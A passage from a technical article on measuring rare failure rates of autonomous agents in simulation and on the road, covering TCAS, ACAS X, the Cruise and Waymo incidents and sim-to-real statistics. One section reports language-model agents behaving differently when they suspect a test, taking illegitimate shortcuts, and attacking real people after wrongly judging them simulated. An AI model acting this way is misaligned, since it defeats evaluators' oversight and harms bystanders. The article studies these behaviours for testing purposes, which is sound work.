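p_g ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The outcomes of the runs stay the same and only the weights change. In the toy example, 450 runs gave the original failure rate with a 10% error. Reweighted for a standard deviation of 1.2, the same runs give the new rate of 43 per 100,000 with an error of about 8%.

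Reweighting old runs works less well when the new distribution favours conditions that those runs rarely included. Suppose a tester has 3.2 million plain runs, and one in 100,000 of them, or about 32, took place in snow. Suppose also that the agent fails in 1% of snowy runs, and the tester wants its failure rate in a place where one run in 100 is snowy. Snow alone would cause 10 failures per 100,000 runs there, but there is a 73% chance that none of the 32 old runs failed, in which case the reweighted estimate would include no failures in snow.

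Irrelevant disturbances add noise here too. Widening 100 of them by 20% multiplies the average squared weight of plain runs by about 47,000.

*Sensitivity analysis* uses the same idea to find out which assumptions matter most. For a normal disturbance with mean zero, the percentage change in the failure rate for each 1% change in σ is approximately

average of (x²/σ² − 1) over the failures

The tester can calculate this sensitivity from failures already found, using the importance weights if the failures were sampled from a proposal distribution. In the toy example it is about 17. Repeating the calculation for every disturbance shows which ones most need better measurements. The sensitivity is reliable only for small changes. In the toy example, extrapolating it to a 20% change predicts a factor of about 22, but the true factor is 13.5. Changing one disturbance at a time also doesn't measure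 the effect of correlations between them.

The risk ratio for TCAS depends far more on whether pilots are assumed to follow its advice than on the software version. On the US model, Espindle and colleagues found that the ratio rose from 1.61% to 9.85% when one of the two pilots ignored the advice. With one pilot still ignoring it, upgrading both aircraft from version 7.0 to 7.1 lowered the ratio only to 9.61%.

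Their results also show that reweighting by category can badly underestimate risk. Against aircraft without TCAS, version 7.0 had a US risk ratio of 10.8% when the other aircraft was level and 16.1% when it was not. Reweighting these figures to the European share of level flight, the most obvious difference, gives 13% to 14%, but the risk ratio on the European model was 23.1%. Even with no level aircraft, the reweighted figure would be only 16.1%, so most of the gap must have other causes. For example, the European model used radar data with a larger share of traffic near airports and allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre per encounter.

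### Worst-case rates

A tester can choose a set of plausible distributions instead of just one, and report the highest failure rate that any of them produces. If the standard deviation in the toy example could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 43 per 100,000, a range that spans a factor of about 1,500.

A tester could also average the failure rate over the possible values of σ. If 0.8, 1 and 1.2 are equally likely, the average is 15 per 100,000, about five times the rate at σ = 1, and nearly all of it comes from σ = 1.2. Using only the best guess for σ therefore tends to understate the risk.

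Both calculations still assume a normal distribution. A broader set contains every distribution g, of whatever shape, whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assumed distribution f is at most some limit D. The worst member of this set is surprisingly simple. Rearranging probability among the failures, or among the safe runs, uses up divergence without raising the failure rate. The worst distribution therefore multiplies the probability of every failure by one factor and the probability of every safe run by another. If p is the failure rate under f, the worst-case rate p′ is the larger solution of

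p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) = D

With D = 0.001, the toy agent's worst-case failure rate is 53 per 100,000, or 17 times the rate under the assumed distribution. The distribution that produces this worst case is so close to the assumed one that 1,000 recorded values would hardly help to tell them apart.

The calculation needs only p, but the result depends heavily on D, and no formula can give the right value for D. A set large enough to include every realistic change will also include absurd ones, in which the extra probability falls exactly where this agent is weak. It will still exclude any condition that has zero probability under f, because including one would make the divergence infinite. If the original estimate of p missed a failure mode, the worst-case rate is calculated from a number that is too low.

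### Conditions that change, sometimes because of the agent

An accurate operating distribution can go out of date. Katz and colleagues note that the design of TCAS relies on assumptions about traffic density and aircraft performance that suited the 1990s. According to EUROCONTROL, aircraft in European airspace fly higher and at more varied speeds than when engineers built the older encounter models, and better warning tools on the ground change how aircraft behave in close encounters. The number of navigation points in one control centre's system rose from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years.

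Safety decisions can be slow. Holland and colleagues report that developing and validating TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years, even though it contained only a few changes. *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) cites an estimate that two known faults in version 7.0 would cause one collision every three years in Europe. It warns that the estimate used event rates from 2002 and 2005 and needed newer data.

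People also respond to the agent, so putting it into service can change the distribution of operating conditions. TCAS version 7.0 sometimes told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", meaning they should climb or descend more slowly. Monitoring between 2001 and 2005 found that unexpectedly many pilots did the opposite. The standard simulated pilot always complies, so simulations with that pilot could not have included this danger.

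Pilots might follow instructions from ACAS X more or less often than those from TCAS. EUROCONTROL found that ACAS X gives about 60% fewer instructions, and warns that frequent false alarms can lead pilots to ignore a system. Fewer alarms might therefore improve compliance, which would make ACAS X safer than it appears in the simulations. But SESAR found that an earlier version could produce unusual sequences of instructions that pilots might not follow, and that its benefits depended more on compliance than TCAS's did. Simulating both systems with the same encounters and the same pilot behaviour makes the comparison precise, but leaves out both of these possible effects on compliance.

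The same could happen on the road. Suppose a self-driving car is half as likely as a human driver to hit a pedestrian who steps out in front of it. If people notice that it nearly always stops, and step out three times as often, it will hit 50% more pedestrians than human drivers do. A simulation in which pedestrians step out equally often in front of both would predict that the self-driving car hits half as many as human drivers do.

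## Why can a simulator not reveal failures that its parameters cannot express?

An operating distribution can assign probabilities only to conditions that the simulator can produce. A simulator's *parameterization* is the list of quantities it can vary, with their possible values. Everything else is either fixed, such as weather that is always clear, or absent, such as pedestrians in a program that contains only cars. Changing the probabilities cannot add a missing condition to the test, so the test would still lack those conditions even if the tester knew the frequency of every condition on the list.

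### Two parts of the real failure rate

Suppose a share m of real runs involves some condition that the simulator cannot represent. Let p_out be the agent's failure rate in those runs and p_in its failure rate in all the others. The real failure rate is then

p_real = (1 − m) p_in + m p_out

A perfect test in the simulator measures only p_in. In the toy example, p_in is 3.2 per 100,000. Suppose a condition that is missing from the simulator occurs in one of every 10,000 real runs and makes the agent fail half the time. It contributes

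0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005

or 5 failures per 100,000. The real failure rate is therefore 8.2 per 100,000, about 2.6 times the simulated one.

More runs do not correct the estimated failure rate, which is 3.2 per 100,000 after 3.2 million plain runs, with a standard error of 0.3, and still 3.2 after 320 million, with a standard error of 0.03. A developer who eliminates nine tenths of the failures found in simulation cuts the simulated failure rate by 90% but the real one by only 35%.

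If a search misses a failure region that the simulator can represent, a better proposal distribution or enough plain Monte Carlo runs would eventually find it. A condition missing from the simulator is a bigger problem, because every method will miss the failures that depend on it. Researchers usually check a new method against a large plain Monte Carlo test in the same simulator, and both will give 3.2 per 100,000 whatever the agent's real-world failure rate.

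Deciding which real runs a simulator can represent takes some judgement, because real sensors always have some noise and so no real flight exactly matches a simulation with perfect sensors. It makes more sense to count a real run as representable if the simulator can produce one similar enough for the agent to have the same outcome. A simulator can also produce failures that could not happen in reality. For one near collision that Lee and colleagues found when testing ACAS X, they could not tell whether real aircraft could ever get into the starting positions.

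### A bound that is true but too loose

There is a general limit on how far apart the real and simulated failure rates can be. The *total variation distance* between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Let P describe real runs and Q simulated ones. "The agent fails" is one of the events A, so

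|p_real − p_sim| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this distance is never more than 1, even if the simulator leaves something out. In the example, if the simulator is right about everything except the missing condition, the distance is exactly m, or 0.0001. The real failure rate is then at most 3.2 + 10 = 13.2 per 100,000, which is not far above the true rate of 8.2.

But no real simulator is accurate in every other respect, and the total variation distance includes every discrepancy, whether or not it matters to the agent. A 1% error in the standard deviation of X changes the toy example's failure rate by only about 18%, but the distance is then about 0.0048, so the bound allows a failure rate of up to 0.49%, about 150 times the simulated one. With 100 irrelevant disturbances that are each off by 1%, the bound allows more than 5%. If the real sensors have noise and the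 simulated ones have none, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any failure rate.

A bound of this kind can be useful for an agent that fails one time in ten. For an agent that fails once in a million runs, the bound is useful only if the tester can prove that the distance is smaller than one in a million. By the rule of three, ruling out a missing condition that occurs once in a million runs takes about three million real recordings, all of which must be checked for anything the simulator lacks. The same number of real runs of the agent without a failure would show directly that its failure rate is below one in a million. The recordings are easier to collect in one respect, because they can come from vehicles with human drivers.

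### What three simulators left out

The table lists what varied in three of the tests described so far. The last column gives examples of failures that no search could have found, however long it ran.

| Test | What varied | What was fixed or missing | Examples of failures it could not find |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, by Lee and colleagues | Starting situations; how pilots flew when not following advice | Sensors had no noise; pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay; every aircraft had the same system; no early traffic alerts | A near collision caused by a false reading, or by a pilot who ignored the advice |
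| Interstate 80, by O'Kelly and colleagues | Starting positions, angles and speeds; driving styles | One stretch of road; six vehicles; constant weather | A crash in heavy rain, or with a pedestrian |
| Commercial truck, by Warner and colleagues | Error in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle | One kind of manoeuvre; the planner always knew the vehicle was there | A crash after the sensors missed the vehicle completely |

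Some of these omissions matter a great deal. For example, the risk ratio of TCAS rose sixfold when one of the two pilots ignored its advice. The search by Lee and colleagues could not have produced such an encounter because its simulated pilots always obeyed. Lee and colleagues mention that random models of sensors, aircraft dynamics and pilot response could be added later.

In the two-aircraft searches by Lee's team, some near collisions happened because one aircraft was turning unusually fast. The three-aircraft searches used the same software and sensors but found no failures of this kind. The team attributes this to the starting model, in which all three aircraft head for the same point. A reader who saw only the three-aircraft results might have concluded that fast turns were harmless.

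The limits on each quantity matter as much as which quantities vary. In the test on Interstate 80, every car started within 25 centimetres of the middle of its lane, pointing within 3.6 degrees of straight ahead, at between 10 and 20 metres per second. A search could therefore find the worst combination of small misalignments, but it could not begin a run with a car stopped across two lanes. O'Kelly and colleagues say their simulator can vary the weather, but this experiment did not vary it. The later test of OpenPilot did, and bright sun or rain played a part in every group of failures.

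The truck test is also narrow in that it varies only one kind of sensor error. Warner and colleagues leave errors in heading and speed to future work, and say they have not explored the gap between simulation and reality.

The methods that are best at measuring small failure rates give testers good reasons to limit the number of parameters in a simulator. Each added parameter needs an assumed distribution and tends to make importance weights less stable.

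### A pedestrian under the car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was crossing a San Francisco intersection next to a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then pulled over towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of the company's cars in more than five million miles.

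Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from that report and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car's predictions put the Nissan and the pedestrian on crossing paths, but its software does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
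| −2.0 | The car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.8 | She enters the car's lane, and braking at once would still avoid her |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 19 miles per hour and registers a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | The car stops, and a twentieth of a second later starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop, after detecting that a wheel was slipping |

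Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Pulling over after a collision was a safety feature, meant to get the car out of traffic. Here it made the pedestrian's injuries worse, because the car had registered the collision as a side impact, with nobody underneath it. The car's body had largely hidden the pedestrian from its lidar just before the impact, and an error in locating the car on its map also contributed to its moving after the collision.

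To reproduce this accident, a simulator would need a second vehicle that can throw a pedestrian into the car's lane, and sensors that can lose the pedestrian at close range. It would also have to keep running after the first contact. The Interstate 80 and truck simulations both end at the first collision, so no search of them can find a failure in what the agent does next. The accident does not show what Cruise's own simulators could represent.

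The Cruise crash shows how a condition can be left out of a simulator. Somebody has to decide which quantities the simulator should vary, and people naturally leave out whatever seems absurd. Koopman notes that Cruise staff called the demand to track a pedestrian through this kind of impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that accidents caused by other people are to be expected, and that a self-driving car needs a reasonable response to the vast majority of them. The exact sequence may never happen again, but the general condition, a person ending up under the car, is easy to describe in advance.

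### Hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

The second incident involved familiar conditions at a new scale. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and stayed there. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and that the same procedure had worked in smaller outages.

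Waymo (2026) later reported to the California regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some caused by ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

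A made-up example shows how this can happen without any change in how each car behaves. Suppose remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute, and 800 cars each normally send one request per hour of driving, or about 13 a minute in total. If an outage doubles the requests from 200 of the cars, the total rises to about 17 a minute and the assistants keep up. If it doubles the requests from all 800, the total rises to about 27 a minute and a queue forms. The queue grows until 200 cars are standing still, each waiting about ten minutes. The 600 cars still driving then send 20 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle.

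In a simulator with one Waymo car and an assistant who always answers promptly, a dark traffic light causes no trouble. If the tester made the length of the assistant's delay a disturbance, long stops would appear. But the failure rate treats runs as independent draws from a distribution, and on the night of the blackout the delays were not independent, because one cause delayed hundreds of cars at once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says the surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) describes robotaxis blocking one another and warns that such a jam may be hard to clear with an approach that treats each car as independent.

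Waymo's answer to the regulator about the outage does not mention simulation, so it does not show whether engineers had simulated a blackout on this scale. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. If that is right, even a perfect simulation of the car would have missed it, because the failure was in the service around the car. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

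### Every simulated run is a test

Changing a simulator's parameters does not change the fact that every run is a simulation. In a driving simulator, all the camera images come from a graphics program, so if the software reacts differently to real images, no number of simulated runs will show it. A language-model agent may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a tester ran such an agent 10,000 times and saw no failures, the rule of three would put its failure rate in tests below 0.03%. But the agent would have voiced suspicion in all but about 400 of those runs, and 400 runs without a failure show only that its failure rate when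 it doesn't suspect a test is below 0.75%. Even this bound may be too low, because an agent can recognise a test without writing that it has.

It is not obvious whether this raises or lowers the measured failure rate. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests at OpenAI with the same models facing similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests overstated the danger. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one. A model's belief about what a test is for may therefore affect its behavior more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

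A small experiment on another model had a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic models on a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used only one task, and its author calls the results very tentative. If the difference between the models is real, testers cannot assume that a new model will react to being tested as the previous one did.

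In both experiments, a tester can change what the prompt says about the setting, which makes part of a fixed condition variable. The setting itself stays the same, and the agent may not believe the prompt.

Agents also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. A failure in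 a test that the agent recognises still counts against it, because it may mistake real work for a test, but good behaviour in such a test is much weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

### Putting more of the world into the simulator

O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their search can find dangerous situations even if the operating distribution is inaccurate. This is true when the distribution gives a condition the wrong probability, because the search can make that condition more common, but the search can't find conditions that are absent. They also describe real-world testing as in some sense still the gold standard, and note that it exposes a car to a wider variety of unpredictable conditions.

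The most direct remedy is to add parameters, as the OpenPilot study did with the weather. Testers can often save effort by varying effects instead of causes. For example, a parameter for late replies from remote assistants covers a blackout, a broken cable, a staff shortage and causes that nobody has thought of. The truck test does this too, since an error in a vehicle's perceived position could come from fog or a badly mounted sensor. But the simulator still needs a parameter for each effect. A parameter that shifts a vehicle's perceived position cannot make the vehicle disappear, and one that delays a single car's replies does not make 200 cars block each other.

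With *log replay*, the tester doesn't write a list but feeds the agent recordings of real drives, which contain real sensor noise and whatever odd objects were on the road. This covers conditions that nobody thought to model, but only if they occurred during recording. The missing condition in the toy example occurs in one run in 10,000, so a tester needs about 30,000 recorded runs for a 95% chance of having at least one example.

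Replay also becomes unreliable once the agent acts differently from the recorded car. A recording of the Cruise accident could show whether new software tracks the pedestrian for longer. But if the new software brakes earlier, the rest of the recording still shows the view from the original car's position, and the other recorded drivers cannot react to the change.

A *learned world model* can overcome this second limit. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what an agent will sense next after any action, so the simulated surroundings respond to what the agent does. It can also combine things that never appeared together in the data, such as a dark traffic light and a pedestrian lying in the road. Such a model may give some probability to almost any condition, so that few are strictly missing. But if a condition never occurred in the recordings, nothing in the training pushes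 its probability towards the right value. A condition that really occurs in one run in 10,000 might occur in one in a trillion in the model, and plain Monte Carlo would then almost certainly miss it. A search could still reach it, but the model may be just as wrong about what happens next, such as how a car moves with a person under its wheels. An engineer can check a failure found this way on a test track, using a dummy for the pedestrian, but this doesn't test whether the model gave the failure the right probability.

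## Can real-world data check or correct a simulated failure rate?

Testing on a track can confirm that a simulated failure could really happen, but checking how often it happens takes real runs from ordinary use. Real runs are expensive, so researchers combine a small number of them with a large number of simulated ones. Combining them works well for averages and common failures, but for very rare failures it saves little real testing unless the tester already has strong reason to trust the simulator.

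### Correcting the simulator with matched runs

In *paired correction*, the tester takes n real runs and re-creates each one in the simulator as closely as possible. The tester also simulates N further runs, where N is much larger than n. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The corrected failure rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ simⱼ + (1/n) Σ (realᵢ − simᵢ)

The first term is the ordinary simulated failure rate, and the second is the simulator's average error in the matched runs. If both sets of runs come from the operating distribution, the simulated results cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is.

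Suppose a robot fails in 4% of 100,000 simulated runs. In 200 matched runs, the real robot fails 12 times and the simulated one 7 times, including 6 runs in which both fail. The real robot's 5 additional failures in 200 runs give a correction of 2.5 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated 4% gives an estimated failure rate of 6.5%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The 200 real runs alone would give an estimate of 6%, with a standard error of 1.7 points.

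Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined real and simulated trials of a robot arm that picks up objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and built a digital copy of each object from a photograph. Adding 700 extra simulated objects to 60 real ones shrank the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have taken over a quarter more effort than the combined method to reach the same interval. When they tested another control program from three easy starting positions, the real and simulated scores were uncorrelated, and the simulator gave no benefit.

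*Sim2Val* measures how much the correlation matters. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a coefficient that gives a poor simulator less influence. With n matched runs and k extra simulated ones, the variance of the estimate is then

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) · (variance of the real results)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In a driving test with 138 matched runs through intersections, they measured the closest distance to another vehicle. The correlation was 0.995, and the correction reduced the variance by 83%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 runs for the same precision. The simulator had reconstructed the same recorded drives, which probably helped.

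Such a high correlation is much harder to achieve for rare failures. If real and simulated failures are equally rare, ρ is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces in the matching run. If it reproduces half of them, the variance falls by only a quarter, even with unlimited simulation, so measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes 75 million real runs instead of 100 million. To need only one million real runs, the simulator would have to reproduce 99.5% of the real failures.

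A tester with few real runs cannot measure this correlation. Suppose the simulated failure rate is one in a million, and 1,000 matched runs show no disagreement. By the rule of three, real and simulated results could still disagree in 3 runs per 1,000, so the real failure rate could be about 3,000 times the simulated one. The calculated correction and its standard error would both be zero, and a careless tester might think the matched runs had confirmed the simulated rate. But 1,000 real runs without a failure would give the same limit without a simulator.

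Choosing which simulated runs to repeat in the real world helps with only one kind of error, which is counting safe runs as failures. If the tester reproduces 100 simulated failures on a track and the real agent fails in 60 of them, the simulator has probably overstated that part of the failure rate. But the failures the simulator missed are among the runs it classified as safe, and finding those takes ordinary real-world testing. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates averages, and they leave rare extremes to future work.

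### Betting on the next real result

Paired correction needs a simulated copy of each real run. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, propose a method that does not. It uses a bank of simulators, which may all be wrong, to decide how much weight each real result should get. Each round has four steps:

1. Average the simulators' predictions of the robot's mean result, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier real results well. Call this average m, and the corresponding average of their variances v.
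2. Compare m with the running estimate τ, and bet that the next real result will be on the same side of τ as m. The stake is λ|m − τ|/v, up to a maximum of 1, where λ is a chosen constant.
3. Run the real robot. An imaginary gambler's wealth grows if the bet was right and shrinks if it was wrong.
4. Recalculate τ as the average of all the real results so far, weighted by their stakes.

The stake follows the Kelly criterion, a gambling rule that bets more when the expected advantage is large compared with the uncertainty. As τ approaches the simulators' prediction, the stake shrinks and new results hardly change the estimate. This keeps the estimate stable if the prediction is good, but can keep it inaccurate if the prediction is slightly wrong.

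The gambler's wealth is a check on the simulators. If the bets have no advantage, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of growing twentyfold. Large gains are therefore evidence that the simulators can predict something about the real robot, though Mahboob and colleagues warn that the gains do not measure the probability that the estimate is better than a plain average.

The method was tested on a robot arm that moves a bucket about 10 centimetres, with error measured as the final distance from the target. The "simulators" were distributions of possible errors, with no model of the arm. Most banks of these distributions estimated the average error more accurately than a plain average did, especially towards the end of the 30 trials. A bank of 17 deliberately skewed distributions did not help. The evidence is limited, because the 90 test sequences were overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials.

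In a second test, a simulated humanoid robot stood in for the real one. With 50 simulated runs for each method, betting did better than a plain average and paired correction did worse. With 3,200 extra simulated runs instead of 20, paired correction did about as well as betting.

Neither experiment involved rare failures, and the method is of little use for estimating them. Its estimate is a weighted average of real results, so if no real run has failed, the estimate is zero whatever the simulators predict.

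### How often will something new turn up?

Matched runs also require a simulator that can re-create what happened. For conditions that nobody thought to include, we can at least use real records to estimate how often something new turns up. The *Good–Turing estimate* does this with a simple count. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose each trip belongs to one kind, such as "ordinary", "mattress on the road" or "horse in the bus lane", and kind j has probability pⱼ. The chance that n trips miss kind j and the next trip produces it is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. Adding up over all kinds gives the probability that the next trip is of a new kind:

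P(new) = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

Now consider all n + 1 trips together. Kind j appears exactly once among them with probability (n + 1)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ, because any of the n + 1 trips could be the one. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is therefore (n + 1) times P(new). For large n, this gives

P(new) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

If 12 kinds of surprise each occur exactly once in 10,000 trips, the chance that the next trip brings a new kind is about 12/10,000, or one in 830. If hardly any kinds occurred twice, the standard error is about √12/10,000, so the estimate is 0.12% give or take 0.035 percentage points. Adding the 12 known surprises to the simulator doesn't reduce this figure, because it covers only kinds not yet seen.

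The figure estimates m, the share of real runs that the simulator cannot represent, if engineers have added everything seen so far. It says nothing about harm. Suppose the simulated failure rate is one in a million. If the agent fails in one of every 1,000 new situations, they add 1.2 failures per million trips. If it fails in half of them, they add 600. The 12 surprises it has already met are some guide to which is closer, but if it handled all 12 safely, the rule of three still allows it to fail in about a quarter of such situations. (The exact limit for so small a sample is 22%.)

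The count also depends on how people sort trips into kinds. If a horse in the bus lane and a horse in the car lane count as separate kinds, more surprises will have been seen only once, and the estimate will be higher. If every trip counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. Someone also has to notice the surprises, which is difficult when the agent drives past them without reacting.

Finally, the derivation assumes that trips are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Records from Phoenix in summer cannot show how often a car would meet something new in a snowy city. Trips are also not independent when one event affects many of them. A citywide power cut may appear in hundreds of trips on one evening, so it would not count as a kind of surprise seen once, although it was a single event. Counting days instead of trips would avoid this mistake but leave far fewer observations.

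### How much road testing can a simulated result replace?

*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets a tester combine road testing with earlier evidence, including simulation. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) applied a version of it to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* because earlier calculations of the miles required had left out everything known before road testing.

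Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a *prior distribution*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few testers could justify such a detailed belief about a rate near one in 100 million. In conservative Bayesian inference, the tester instead makes one or two statements they can defend, then uses whichever prior distribution fits those statements and gives the least favourable answer.

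Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that a car's death rate is no higher than b, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A simulation has estimated the car's rate at ε, a tenth of b. The tester has confidence θ that the real rate is no higher than ε, and makes no claim about what the rate would be if it were higher than ε.

The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−nε) at the first rate and about e^(−nb) at the second. After n miles without a death, the confidence is therefore at least

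θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nb)]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (b − ε)

| Confidence in the simulated result before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Without any prior evidence, the standard calculation requires 275 million miles. A tester who is 90% confident in the simulation can cut that by nearly three quarters, but one who is 50% confident can't cut it at all. A lower simulated death rate makes little difference. If the simulation had put the rate at a hundredth of the human rate instead of a tenth, a tester with 90% confidence would still need 69 million miles.

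The result therefore depends almost entirely on θ, and more simulations cannot raise θ much because they reduce only the sampling error. A record of accurate predictions for earlier versions of the car would be better evidence, but the tester would still have to argue that the new version resembles the old ones.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that naive attempts at conservatism can make an assessment too optimistic. In the example above, a tester who assumes, out of caution, that a bad car would be ten times as deadly as a human driver would need only 7 million miles at 90% prior confidence instead of 76 million, because driving without a fatality quickly rules out a car that dangerous.

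A single death can also reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, unless the tester can also defend a lower limit on the death rate. Without that limit, the least favourable prior puts the 90% on a rate of practically zero, which the death makes very unlikely.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides when a car should intervene to avoid danger. This software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real threat. They found that failure records can also mislead if they omit the type of failure, which can make even a deliberately conservative analysis dangerously optimistic. Their method assumes that decisions are independent and conditions are stable, which they describe as an approximation at best.

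### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles to provide direct evidence about some failures. In the United States, operators must report crashes to the federal regulator, but only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate crash rates.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

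Results for categories with few crashes were often inconclusive. The cars had only three crashes with cyclists, so their true rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. They had no fatal crashes, but only about 1.1 would be expected at the human rate, so there would be a one-in-three chance of seeing none even if the cars were no safer than human drivers.

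Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles through June 2026. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | Yes |
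| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | Yes |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | Yes |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | Yes |
| Head-on, with airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | No |
| Following another collision, with airbag deployed | 30 | 19 | No |

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because even this mileage is too small for a significant result.

The expected numbers depend on several choices. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The serious-injury figure leaves out crashes for which Waymo could not obtain a police report, and adding three crashes would double it.

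Driverless cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes above a certain severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was occupied. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%.

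Both outside studies rely on descriptions written by the companies. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions, and its classifications tended to reflect the company's point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way.

### Has anyone checked a simulated prediction?

The closest thing to a published prediction is a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and simulated Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

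There have been too few deaths in real-world driving to confirm this yet. The study also started from human drivers' crashes, so it could not predict any new kinds that driverless cars might cause. There appears to be no published comparison between the crash rate a company predicted by simulation before release and its cars' actual rate afterward.

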